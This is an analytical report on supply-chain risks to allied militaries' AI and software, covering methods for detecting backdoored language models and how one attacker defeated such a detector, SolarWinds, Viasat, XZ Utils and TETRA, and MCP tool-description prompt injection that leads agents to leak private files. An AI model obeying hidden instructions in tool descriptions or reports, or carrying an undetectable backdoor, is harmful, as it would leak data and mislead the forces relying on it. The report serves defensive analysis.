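Testers can improve their odds of finding a backdoor in some ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set one off. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Testers can also make a language model's choice of words more random than usual, which makes some backdoors more likely to go off without their trigger. With such a setting, one of Pallakonda and colleagues' agents issued its malicious command in about 1.28 percent of conversations without the trigger. By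 the same formula, a tester who ran 300 such conversations would have only about a 2 percent chance of missing the backdoor. Additional training by the attacker roughly halved the rate, to 0.66 percent, which would raise the chance of missing it to about 14 percent. The tester must still recognise a malicious command when one appears.

### Looking for the backdoor directly

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft have built a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. They noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. Given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, a backdoored model often reproduces some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs, picks out recurring fragments and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable, and the model processes it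 almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms, according to Khilar. However, it needs the model's weights, so a customer who rents a hosted model cannot use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that the team tested it only on language models. The vehicle-marking tool is not a language model, so those tests do not cover it.

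Triggers are harder to recover when they are situations rather than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, for example "the year is 2028", from models whose backdoor behavior they already knew. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings. A partial answer may still help an investigator. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to the trigger of a public sleeper-agent model, though none of them activated the backdoor.

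Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. It looks for a token that the early layers have become unusually sensitive to, using a few clean fine-tuned models to establish how much change is normal. The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models.

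Khilar then defeated the method by penalising the telltale pattern during training. At every strength of penalty, the method found neither of the two backdoors tested, and both still worked perfectly. There is also no evidence that the method works on models much above a billion weights. Khilar quotes TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, which similarly found that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

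There may be a mathematical limit to how much detectors can improve. Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who constructs certain kinds of network directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. For one class of networks, even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. The proofs do not cover every kind of model, or attackers who can only insert poisoned data, but they mean that a clean scan cannot guarantee in general that a model has no backdoor.

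Another option is to monitor an agent's commands before they run, using a system built by Pallakonda and colleagues. A small, fast model screens every command, and a larger one uses the conversation to check whether the most suspicious commands fit the user's request. In the recommended set-up, the monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate ones. But the test used the same malicious command in different conversations, so it provides little evidence of how the monitor would handle a new one.

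A model that only sorts things into categories issues no commands that could be intercepted. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates an attack on this kind of model, in which a language model misclassifies security alerts. At a military communications conference in May 2026, Høyheim and colleagues presented a study of a much smaller neural network that labels computer traffic as benign or malicious, a task military security centres also need done.

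Høyheim and colleagues used a network in which each node either passes a signal on or outputs zero. For any one input, the nodes that pass a signal on form "active paths" from the input to the answer. Along those paths, the whole calculation reduces to a weighted sum of the input's features, so each feature contributes its value multiplied by its weight. They computed these contributions for each traffic record, grouped similar records and looked at which features set the groups apart. If the model labels one group benign almost entirely because of a feature that should hardly matter, an analyst has reason to be suspicious.

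The team planted a trigger, an unusual value in one field, in 1 percent of about 1.9 million traffic records. The resulting model recognised about 91 percent of malicious traffic without the trigger but only 5 percent with it. The method separated the records into two groups, and all 3,233 records in the smaller group carried the trigger. The team then cut the connections the trigger relied on, without retraining the model. Detection of malicious traffic with the trigger returned to 91 percent, with almost no loss on clean traffic. In a second experiment, with a trigger spread over two fields, detection rose from zero to 90 percent.

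These are good results on an easy case. The network had only about 10,500 weights, the data came from simulated attacks, and the people looking for the backdoor had planted it. The groups were less distinct with the two-field trigger, so a more complicated trigger might escape detection. The method also cannot distinguish a backdoor from a harmless quirk of the data, which leaves the decision to an analyst who knows the subject.

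The method's main limitation is that it needs data in which the trigger already appears. A force that trains its own detector on a borrowed data set would have that data, but one that downloads a finished model often would not. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unusable in that case.

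## Compromise through software packages, updates and service access

AI systems depend on ordinary software, which has a longer record of real attacks than AI models. Several of those attacks reached armed forces or their suppliers.

### The SolarWinds update

SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that administrators use to monitor and manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019 and first inserted test code into Orion, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In February 2020 the intruders began inserting malicious code into a file that SolarWinds then included in several updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. SolarWinds didn't know the updates contained a backdoor, so even customers who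 installed only genuine updates got it.

The file lay dormant for about two weeks. It then gathered information about the customer's system and contacted a server that the intruders controlled. They used the information to decide which customers to pursue further. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, but that the intruders exploited fewer than 100 of them. An official from the National Security Council counted nine federal agencies among the victims. A security company found the campaign in November 2020, about eight months after the first altered update came out.

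David McKeown, the US Department of Defense's chief information security officer, told senators in April 2021 that the department had 1,500 copies of the software and that 560 of them contained the backdoor (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Future Cybersecurity Architectures*, 2021). He said the department's sensors had detected no sign of compromise, and that specialist teams had searched more thoroughly in "a few instances" and also found nothing. He evidently meant that nobody had used the backdoor, since the 560 copies were themselves compromised.

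Paulus nevertheless writes that the Russians gained access to Defense Department systems. One of the articles she cites, The Record's *Cyber Command*, quotes an official who thought the attackers had not compromised defence networks. The department's own account is probably the better guide, because it gives a count of the copies and partly describes the search. But its finding of no compromise depends on what the sensors recorded, and GAO found that uneven record-keeping across federal agencies had limited the evidence they could collect. The Pentagon also seems an obvious target for spies who were picking out high-value customers, though perhaps they avoided it for fear of discovery.

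Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, credited a reform that lets central commands order every part of the military to fix a problem and report back, according to Federal News Network. That helps once somebody has found a backdoor, but it can't explain why nobody used this one in the months before it was found. Joyce also told the senators that the government had no defined audit for suppliers of standard commercial products, although it set requirements for more sensitive uses.

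The intruders reached the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear weapons stockpile. A spokesperson confirmed that the intrusion had affected the agency's business networks, according to The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*. She said in the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that the malware had not affected essential national security functions "at this point". This early finding came within days of the attack becoming public. GAO says the campaign was mainly for espionage, but that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations.

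### The Viasat modems

On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe stopped working. They used KA-SAT, a broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. A subsidiary of the European satellite operator Eutelsat still ran it for Viasat.

Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, later described the attack at a conference, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. On the evening before the invasion, after several failed attempts, the attackers logged in to a remote-access system at a management centre in Turin. They learned how many modems were online, then reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems and used it to send out malware. The malware overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, and between 40,000 and 45,000 of them went offline. The attackers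 also took over thousands of modems and used them to flood the network with requests, which kept disconnected customers from reconnecting.

Sources disagree about whether this was a supply-chain attack. In its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published five weeks after the attack, Viasat said that the intruders had used legitimate management commands. It said it had no evidence that they had used its normal update processes or tampered with its software. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that Viasat did not see the incident as a supply-chain attack. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at the security company SentinelLabs thought it was part of one. Paulus writes that Russian military intelligence "hijacked" the update mechanism.

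Colaluca's later account partly reconciles these versions. Unlike at SolarWinds, nobody seems to have altered an official update. The intruders took control of the equipment that sends software to modems and used it to send something other than an official update. The customer loses the connection either way, but an inspector who checked only Viasat's official software would have found nothing wrong.

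It is also unclear how the intruders got in. In 2022 Viasat blamed a misconfigured remote-access device, but Colaluca later said the company still did not know how the intruders had first gained access. They had not used default passwords or a previously unknown vulnerability, and Viasat had looked into whether an insider was involved.

British and American intelligence blamed Russia for the attack, according to the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*. The presumed target was the Ukrainian military. Contracts Reuters reviewed show that KA-SAT had provided internet access to Ukrainian military and police units, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Viasat said the attack did not affect government customers whose service it managed directly. But the company sold KA-SAT connections mostly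 through distributors, so Ukrainian units could still have been among the customers who lost service.

In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, called the Viasat hack "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war", which many people took to mean military communications. Zetter's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* reports that Zhora later said the armed forces had relied mainly on land lines, with satellite as a backup, and had still been able to coordinate. Critics objected that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellite links once Russia jammed their radios. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zetter that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much.

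Outside assessments are also cautious. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, judged the effect on military and police communications limited. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, thought it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the outage had worsened communications at the front. Hours earlier, Russian hackers had attacked Ukrainian government computers with data-wiping software, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022), so it's hard to separate the effects of the two attacks. Zhora's later account is the most detailed, but an official in a country at war has reasons to play down the damage. Ukraine certainly lost part of a backup service, but there is no good evidence that this changed the course of any battle.

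The effects outside Ukraine are better documented. Modems failed in France and Italy, and operators in Germany lost their remote connection to about 5,800 Enercon wind turbines. The Record describes the turbines as malfunctioning, but Zetter reports that they kept running. In a statement SIPRI cites, Enercon said on 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack, that more than 95 percent were back online. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March. A factory reset could restore the old ones, but replacing them was often quicker.

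Colaluca said that Viasat had not known a large wind farm depended on its service. Distributors dealt with the customers, so the company could not easily tell who would be affected or contact them. An attack meant for one country's army can therefore disrupt businesses elsewhere that neither the attacker nor the supplier had considered.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils, the compression software with the hidden backdoor, is part of most Linux distributions. The contributor who planted the backdoor gradually gained a maintainer's privileges over three years, according to Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Those privileges let the contributor make changes that other people would trust. The altered component would then have reached servers through ordinary Linux updates.

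A person found the backdoor in XZ Utils while investigating why a computer was using an unusual amount of processing power. Automated security tools did not find it, and scanning the source code for common programming mistakes would not have found it either. A bill of materials, which lists the software parts inside a product, would have included XZ Utils, but only as the legitimate component that customers expected.

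Paulus estimates that the backdoor would have let its makers take control of most servers worldwide if the altered version had spread. Neither she nor *Hiding in Plain Sight* names a military victim. The case is good evidence that a patient attacker can gain control of a widely used component, but it provides no evidence of an effect on military operations.

Armed forces use free software of this kind. *Hiding in Plain Sight* gives the example of a surveillance drone whose pictures pass through OpenCV, a popular free image-processing library, before an AI model analyses them. Such a system can depend on hundreds of other components. Ukraine increasingly uses this type of software to recognise targets and guide drones. The vehicle-marking tool might well use OpenCV too, and its integrator would probably know few of the people who maintain the code it depends on.

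Knowing who maintains a software package can raise questions that inspecting the code does not settle. In 2025, researchers raised concerns about easyjson, a widely used code library with links to engineers at the Russian technology company VK. The United States had sanctioned VK's chief executive after the invasion of Ukraine. Nobody found malicious code in the library. They worried that people the Russian government could influence might be able to change it later, which is a much weaker reason for alarm than the XZ backdoor.

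### Access through a service provider

In the Cloud Hopper campaign, hackers associated with China's Ministry of State Security broke into cloud providers and used the providers' access to enter their customers' systems. They stole intellectual property from Western companies this way for at least six years in the 2010s, according to Paulus. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two of the hackers.

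One target was Huntington Ingalls Industries, the largest military shipbuilder in the United States, which builds nuclear-powered submarines for the Navy. Paulus writes that the hackers gained access to its systems through its cloud provider sometime between 2013 and 2018. The access alone was serious, but she does not identify any submarine design or other file that they took, so the loss of military secrets is not established.

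The attackers also did not have to defeat the shipbuilder's defences directly. A provider needs access to the customer systems it maintains, and an intruder who uses that access can look much like an employee at work. The same kind of access to the vehicle-marking tool could expose the army's aerial pictures, their labels and the finished model weights, even if all the software were genuine.

In July 2025 Renee Dudley of ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to work on Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" were meant to supervise them. Dudley warned that the arrangement "could expose" the Pentagon to Chinese hackers. Paulus cites her investigation and a 2024 report in *The Telegraph* that Belarusian engineers had worked on software for Britain's nuclear submarines as examples of how citizens of an adversarial state can enter a military supply chain through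 subcontractors. Their country's laws may require them to disclose information, or its government may put pressure on them.

The Microsoft case concerns a vulnerability and, unlike Cloud Hopper, involves no documented intrusion. The engineers' nationality is not evidence that any of them did anything wrong. The danger depends partly on whether the escorts understand the commands they are given well enough to refuse harmful ones, rather than just typing them in.

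### When no attacker is involved

In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers of Falcon, its security software. Their computers restarted, then crashed while starting up. People had to reset the roughly 8.5 million devices manually, and had to be physically present for those with encrypted disks.

The Pentagon reported "no impact on DoD operations", but some of its computers may still have crashed. The statement also covers only the department, and several defence contractors used Falcon too. In 2023 CrowdStrike announced that it had obtained Impact Level 5 authorisation, the same hosting approval that the AI models on GenAI.mil later received. Such authorisation cannot guarantee that a supplier's next update will work.

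CrowdStrike's faulty update also caused far more visible disruption than SolarWinds. The Russian intruders wanted to remain hidden, so they pursued only a small share of the customers who had received their backdoor, whereas CrowdStrike's error affected customers indiscriminately. An accident at a widely used supplier can therefore do more harm than careful spying to an army that needs its computers within the hour.

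The pause in support for Ukraine's F-16s in March 2025 created the opposite problem: updates the aircraft needed might not arrive. Their radar-jamming equipment helps stop enemy ground stations from guiding missiles at them. Paulus writes that without updates to match new radar frequencies, the aircraft would lose this protection and "would presumably remain grounded".

Washington soon reversed the decision. Paulus describes a risk to the aircraft but gives no example of one grounded by outdated software. The episode still matters for allies because the United States needed no hidden access to create that risk. It openly suspended its help for political reasons, and Ukraine had nobody else to ask.

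Poor connectivity currently protects some weapons from bad updates. Paulus notes that many large military platforms have only limited connections to other platforms or the internet, which somewhat reduces supply-chain risk. Many armed forces want more connectivity, partly so that they can add new functions to equipment through software instead of replacing hardware. Frequent updates would help fix old weaknesses, but an attacker could tamper with any of them, or a supplier could make a mistake. Signing updates and releasing them in stages can reduce these risks.

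### Packages and models for AI developers

Attackers have also targeted software used mainly to build AI. PyTorch is a widely used free toolkit for training and running models. According to Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to a public software registry in December 2022, imitating a PyTorch component. The package stole data about users' computing environments. The PyTorch Foundation dated the incident to 25–30 December and said it involved the "nightly" version, a test version that developers release between the main ones.

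A developer who asked for the real PyTorch toolkit could receive a false component along with it, so the attackers did not have to alter PyTorch itself. A typical AI system contains thousands of packages, and an integrator would struggle to check every name by hand. The damage was probably limited because the attack was brief and affected a test version. But information stolen from a developer's computer may include passwords or keys, which can help an intruder reach more important systems later.

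The second incident, from 2025, is harder to judge. It involved a package that handles permissions for connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to other software. Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre write that someone compromised the package and republished it with malicious files, which let attackers run their own code on developers' computers. They describe it as one of the first compromises to affect an AI pipeline from end to end.

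However, they list the incident as a "vulnerability", which is not the same as a takeover of the package. Their brief account also relies on a blog post from the software company Docker. Without firmer evidence of a takeover, the incident is better treated as a warning about how much access connectors have than as proof that the whole pipeline was compromised.

A fake model could reach developers in much the same way as a fake package. Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre describe a scenario in which an attacker imitates a genuine model on a public hosting site such as Hugging Face. An integrator looking for a vision model might then download the wrong file. Plexal and the Centre present this as a possible attack and do not name an armed force that has been deceived this way.

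They do not name a defence victim of the PyTorch or connector incident either, but this is only weak evidence that there were none. Paulus points out that attacks on military targets often stay secret, and that some well-known incidents may have had an undisclosed military side. A contractor might also have installed a bad package without realising it. Still, secrecy is not evidence of an attack, and the harm documented so far is to developers in general.

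### Easier ways to reach the same target

The known cases support Paulus's caution that bribery or a physical attack may be the easier option. Russian attackers spent more than a year inside SolarWinds before an altered update reached customers. Whoever planted the XZ Utils backdoor spent about three years gaining trust, but it was discovered before it could do damage.

The Viasat attack was quicker, but Russia also had other ways to disrupt Ukrainian communications. Zetter cites a Washington Post report in which a Ukrainian tank commander said that military communications had been "completely paralyzed". Radio jamming caused this. His account shows harm to Ukrainian forces more clearly than anything publicly known about the modem attack.

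An attacker who wants to spy on many organisations at once has more reason to target a supplier they share. The break-in at SolarWinds gave Russian intelligence officers a possible route into nearly 18,000 customers, and they could decide afterwards which ones to pursue. Bribing an insider at each customer would have taken far more work and carried a much greater risk of discovery.

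## How allied forces connect and how a compromise can cross between them

Allies buy from many of the same suppliers, so an attacker who gets into one supplier may reach several armed forces at once. Allies also share technical standards, networks and data, and a compromise can cross through any of these. Two forces may have installed the same faulty component, or different products built to the same flawed standard. An intruder may use a live connection to move from one force's network into another's. A force may also accept false information from an ally even if no one has broken into its own systems.

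There appears to be no public case of an AI compromise spreading from one allied military to another, though allies might well have kept such a case secret. For now, anyone judging the risk has to reason from how allied forces connect and from failures in other kinds of systems.

### Standards, mission networks and data links

NATO's 32 members buy most of their own equipment and make it work together mainly through standardisation agreements. Each country ratifies an agreement and then applies it in its own forces (NATO, 2020). NATO keeps a database that records, among other things, which countries have ratified which agreements. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, says there are thousands of standards, on subjects ranging from firefighting equipment to the length of airfields. One specifies how to state the weight a bridge can carry, so that a tank driver from any member country knows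 whether to cross.

Some standards require more similarity than others. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* lists compatibility and interchangeability as separate aims. Two compatible radios can communicate even if they have no parts in common, whereas interchangeable parts must be similar enough to replace one another.

NATO cannot make its members comply with its standards. CEPA cites a report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, which found that members had sent Ukraine 14 types of howitzer. In its January digital strategy, NATO (2026) tells its own bodies to strive for the strategy's goals but only advises and encourages members to do so. Patchy compliance makes planning harder, but it also means a flaw in a NATO standard won't necessarily be in every member's equipment.

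For a joint operation, countries connect their own networks to form a mission network. The scheme for doing this, Federated Mission Networking, grew partly out of the coalition's network in Afghanistan. Participants agree on specifications beforehand so that their forces can work together from the first day. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023), the NATO command responsible for modernisation, says the aim is to reuse one infrastructure for several mission networks at different classification levels. NATO (2025) counts it as a shortfall when equipment fails to meet the specifications and makes command harder. The scheme's management group includes 43 countries and affiliates, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications.

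Forces also exchange information over tactical data links, which are much narrower. The best known is Link 16, a secure standard for sharing battlefield data. A radar on Link 16 must first turn its raw echoes into confirmed targets, called tracks, and it sends only the tracks. *NATO's digital arsenal*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, points out that this discards echoes that might have revealed a target if combined with another country's. Newer systems, such as Ukraine's Delta, take in the raw data as well.

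### Shared cloud and shared software

In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, the NATO allies announced that they were developing "an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models. CEPA reports that 22 allies had earlier signed a letter of intent to buy a common cloud capability for classified networks. *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (Zuber and Herr, 2026) proposes that each ally keep control of its own data while NATO provides the infrastructure for combining and processing what the allies choose to share.

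NATO already has one large piece of common software, its own version of Palantir's Maven Smart System. It bought the system on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) from NCIA, the NATO agency that handled the purchase. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) from SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters for operations. It connects command systems across NATO's own organisation and has permission to operate on NATO's classified network. It can run any AI model, including ones from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta.

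Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the programme, told a conference that his team had connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year. Military users had built nearly 50 new applications on the platform, and he expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of 2026, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Each connection or application makes the platform more useful, but somebody has to check it.

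Several NATO members also use Maven in their national forces. The software was already active in nine member countries when NATO bought it (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). The American military uses it in every combatant command (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Poland signed a contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026). The deal is worth $300 million and brings Palantir into every branch of the Polish military (Udinmwen, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, 2026).

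*Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that Germany and France have not adopted the system for their own forces because they worry about depending on an American company. AFCEA adds that France has tested its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise, and that the Dutch parliament wants an alternative to Palantir within two years.

For drones, the debate in 2026 has been about the US Government Reference Architecture. Its most relevant part covers autonomy software, which decides how an uncrewed aircraft carries out its mission. The US Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes this part as a standard interface between that software and the aircraft, so that a force can buy the two separately. In one test flight, Anduril's YFQ-44A drone started under software from Shield AI, another American company, and switched to Anduril's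 own software in the air.

A Boeing official says in Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.* that US and Australian pilots will have the technical ability to take turns controlling the same MQ-28 drone. *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* (Newdick, 2026) reports that US air forces in Europe are working to make sure a wide mix of future allied drones can operate together.

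ECFR objects that the architecture is less open than it sounds. The US Air Force manages its integration, updates and distribution, and developers at two European drone manufacturers said substantial parts of the source code were closed to them. A European force that adopted the architecture unchanged could not check exactly what the code does on its aircraft. US export rules also cover some elements of the architecture.

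Two manufacturers are a small sample, and both may compete with American suppliers. The Air Force also published the architecture in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*), after at least some of ECFR's interviews. But a published interface only shows manufacturers how to connect to the software, and they would still need the code to find out what it does.

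### The same component in many forces

The simplest way for a compromise to reach several allied forces is for each to install the same compromised product. If an attacker alters a component at the supplier, as happened at SolarWinds, every force that installs the supplier's genuine release gets the same hidden weakness, even if it tests the release first. The forces do not need to be connected, or even to know that they use the same product.

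Cutting a system off from the internet helps against backdoors that need commands from the attacker. It does much less against a backdoor in a vision model, because the trigger can arrive through the camera. If three armies had built their tools for marking vehicles in images on the same poisoned model, an enemy could trigger the backdoor on three different fronts by painting the same pattern on its vehicles.

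How far this applies to Maven depends on which part is faulty. A compromise of Palantir's platform could affect every customer running the altered version, while a backdoor in one of the AI models would affect only customers who had chosen that model. Public accounts don't show how much code the NATO, American and national versions share, or whether they receive updates at the same time.

Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, told Gray that neither the company nor the US government could switch the system off, and that customers had full operational control. He was answering a fear that Washington might cut allies off. Full control would also help with the separate problem of a bad update, because a customer could delay installing it to see whether it causes trouble elsewhere. But waiting leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer, and it would not have helped much against a backdoor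 as well hidden as the one at SolarWinds.

In April the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven because he found it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers could run the system without Palantir staff, and that any staff they did use would be cleared citizens of the country concerned. This would reduce the danger from foreign engineers with service access, but it would not change what is in the software.

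Drone software may be the clearest example of the trade-off between speed and safety. The Air Force advertises that A-GRA will let it send new behaviours and tactical updates to its entire uncrewed fleet at once, which is valuable when an enemy changes its jamming overnight. But updating that fast would leave little time to notice a mistake on ten aircraft before it reached the rest. If allies bought the same autonomy software and took updates on the same day, the mistake would reach their aircraft too.

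Shared cloud sites can fail together without any compromise. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) recounts how, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served customers from opposing camps. Zuber and Herr argue that cloud systems are more resilient than older ones because they keep copies of data in several places. Those copies protect against the loss of a building, but they may not protect against a faulty program, which the provider could have installed at every site.

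### A flaw in the standard itself

Allies that buy from different companies to avoid common components can still share a vulnerability if those companies all follow the same flawed standard. The standards body may include a weak rule by mistake or as a political compromise. Manufacturers then implement the rule correctly, and their products pass the compliance tests. No single maker can fix the vulnerability without breaking compatibility with the others.

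TETRA, a European standard for two-way radio, is a good example from outside AI. Police, emergency services and some armed forces use it in more than a hundred countries. The standards body ETSI kept TETRA's encryption algorithms secret for decades. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue announced that it had extracted them from a radio and found five vulnerabilities.

The most notorious was in TEA1, one of four algorithms in the standard. TEA1 appeared to use an 80-bit key, but a step inside the algorithm reduced the key to 32 bits. That left about 4.3 billion possible keys, about 280 trillion times fewer than 80 bits would allow, and an ordinary computer could search them quickly. Midnight Blue called the step a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption when it wrote the standard, though the weakness exposes users'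 radio traffic either way.

European emergency services mostly use a different TETRA algorithm, TEA2, in which Midnight Blue did not find the shortened key. But another of the five flaws affected all four algorithms because it was in how radios on the network synchronise their encryption. Under suitable conditions, an attacker could use it to decrypt messages. Manufacturers issued updates for that flaw, while users of TEA1 had to move to another algorithm or add a second layer of encryption.

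In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one manufacturer's product for that second layer cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. The second layer was not part of ETSI's standard, and one product cannot show how common the weakness is. But some users had presumably bought extra encryption because of the 2023 findings, and they may have received much less protection than they paid for. Midnight Blue also concluded that ETSI's fix for the synchronisation flaw did not work.

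The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for linking AI models to other software, offers a comparison that does involve AI, though the known cases are civilian. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and other developers soon adopted it. A program called a server gives the model tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email. Each tool has a plain-language description, which the model uses to determine when and how to use it.

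In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious server could hide instructions in a tool's description. The model would read an instruction to collect private files and pass them on, while the user would see a harmless-looking tool. A server could also change its description after the user had approved it. Perhaps the most worrying finding for an organisation with many connections was that one server's description could alter how the model used a tool from another, trustworthy server.

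The weakness came from the protocol's design rather than an ordinary coding error. The protocol puts outside text in front of a model, and language models do not reliably distinguish information from instructions. The designers knew of this danger, and their specification told developers to treat tool descriptions from untrusted servers with suspicion. It also recommended asking a person before a tool runs, but left that to each product's developers. The first version had no standard way of checking who was connecting. A revision in March 2025 added one for remote connections but made it optional. Products that followed the protocol could therefore differ a good deal in safety.

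In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that the maker of postmark-mcp, a third-party connector, had added a line of code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. Removing the connector solved the problem because the fault was in that component. If the protocol itself is flawed, users who remove one malicious server can still be exposed to another.

Allied forces are now adopting standards that could carry weaknesses in this way. The United States and Britain have signed a declaration on a common data standard for counter-drone systems, according to C-UAS Hub's *US and UK sign declaration to standardize counter drone data systems*. The American task force responsible will require every product in its counter-drone marketplace to meet the standard, Executive Gov reports. In June 2026 nine NATO allies, including France, Poland and Britain, signed a letter of intent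 with the US Army on a counter-drone marketplace, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *USA concluded agreements on countermeasures against drones with nine NATO countries*. Nothing public suggests that the data standard is flawed, but if it were, buying sensors from several companies in the marketplace would not avoid the flaw.

### A live connection between networks

An intruder can also cross directly from one ally's systems to another's. Suppose someone steals the password of an officer in one country's headquarters. The mission network accepts the officer's account, so the intruder can request whatever the officer was allowed to see on an ally's system. The intruder might also send the ally's staff a malicious file, which they will probably trust more than one emailed by a stranger. If the file infects a computer there, the intruder can look for more passwords and repeat the process.

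NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, entered company networks through a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software, as CEPA recounts. It then collected passwords from infected computers and used them, together with vulnerabilities in Windows, to spread through those networks. Firms with offices in Ukraine soon had computers failing in other countries too. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya showed how quickly a local infection can spread through connections that people had set up for good reasons, although it was not an AI compromise and did not cross between allied militaries.

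A country that joins a mission network may gain many connections at once. Sweden has been linking its classified network to that of the US Army in Europe and Africa. In DVIDS's *Sweden Joins USAREUR-AF Mission Partner Network*, a Swedish officer welcomes the prospect of communicating with "a lot of other connected partners" as well as the Americans. As more partners join, Sweden gets more from the arrangement but also has to rely on more countries to protect their accounts. CEPA warns that one country's weak cybersecurity can make shared data a liability for all.

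An intruder could also exploit an ally's AI agents. Suppose an agent reads incoming reports and can search classified files. A report with hidden instructions might cause it to find certain files and include them in its reply, much as a poisoned tool description did in the MCP demonstrations. The report would contain no program code for a malware scanner to catch. Whether this worked would depend on the agent's permissions and on whether a person checked the reply.

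In a federated network, each country runs its own network and decides what to release, so connecting two networks does not give everyone access to everything. David told his audience that Maven had the alliance's most advanced platform for controlling access by identity and need to know. But he was promoting the programme, and access controls work only if they are configured correctly, as the US Army found with its NGC2 prototype.

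Incompatibility can also be a crude protection. CEPA reports that Australia, Britain and the United States, which cooperate closely under the AUKUS partnership, had no common accreditation standard for handling data. Their teams could not work on the same document or turn on their cameras in online meetings. This incompatibility hindered their work, but it would also have made it harder for an intruder to move between their systems.

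### Data that an ally accepts as true

A force can harm an ally without sending it malicious code. Suppose one country's tool for labelling vehicles in drone video has a backdoor that makes it miss vehicles with a certain mark. The tool examines video of a road with such vehicles on it and reports that the road is empty. An ally receives the report in the correct format, from a genuine account, and moves its troops accordingly. A security team could inspect every computer the ally owns and find nothing wrong.

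The ally may also have no practical way to check what it receives. Link 16 sends tracks without the radar echoes behind them, so the receiving force has to trust the system that produced them. Sharing the drone video or raw radar data would let the ally check for itself, but it would also require more computing power and bring much more outside data into the ally's systems, including data an attacker might have prepared.

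Agreement between countries can be misleading. A commander will reasonably become more confident when two armies report a column of tanks at the same crossroads, but the second report adds little if both armies used the same vision model or bought the same commercial satellite picture. The commander can't tell this from a message that gives only the vehicles' position and type. If the reports are wrong and a third army trains its own model on the combined reports, the mistake can last longer because it is then in that model's weights too.

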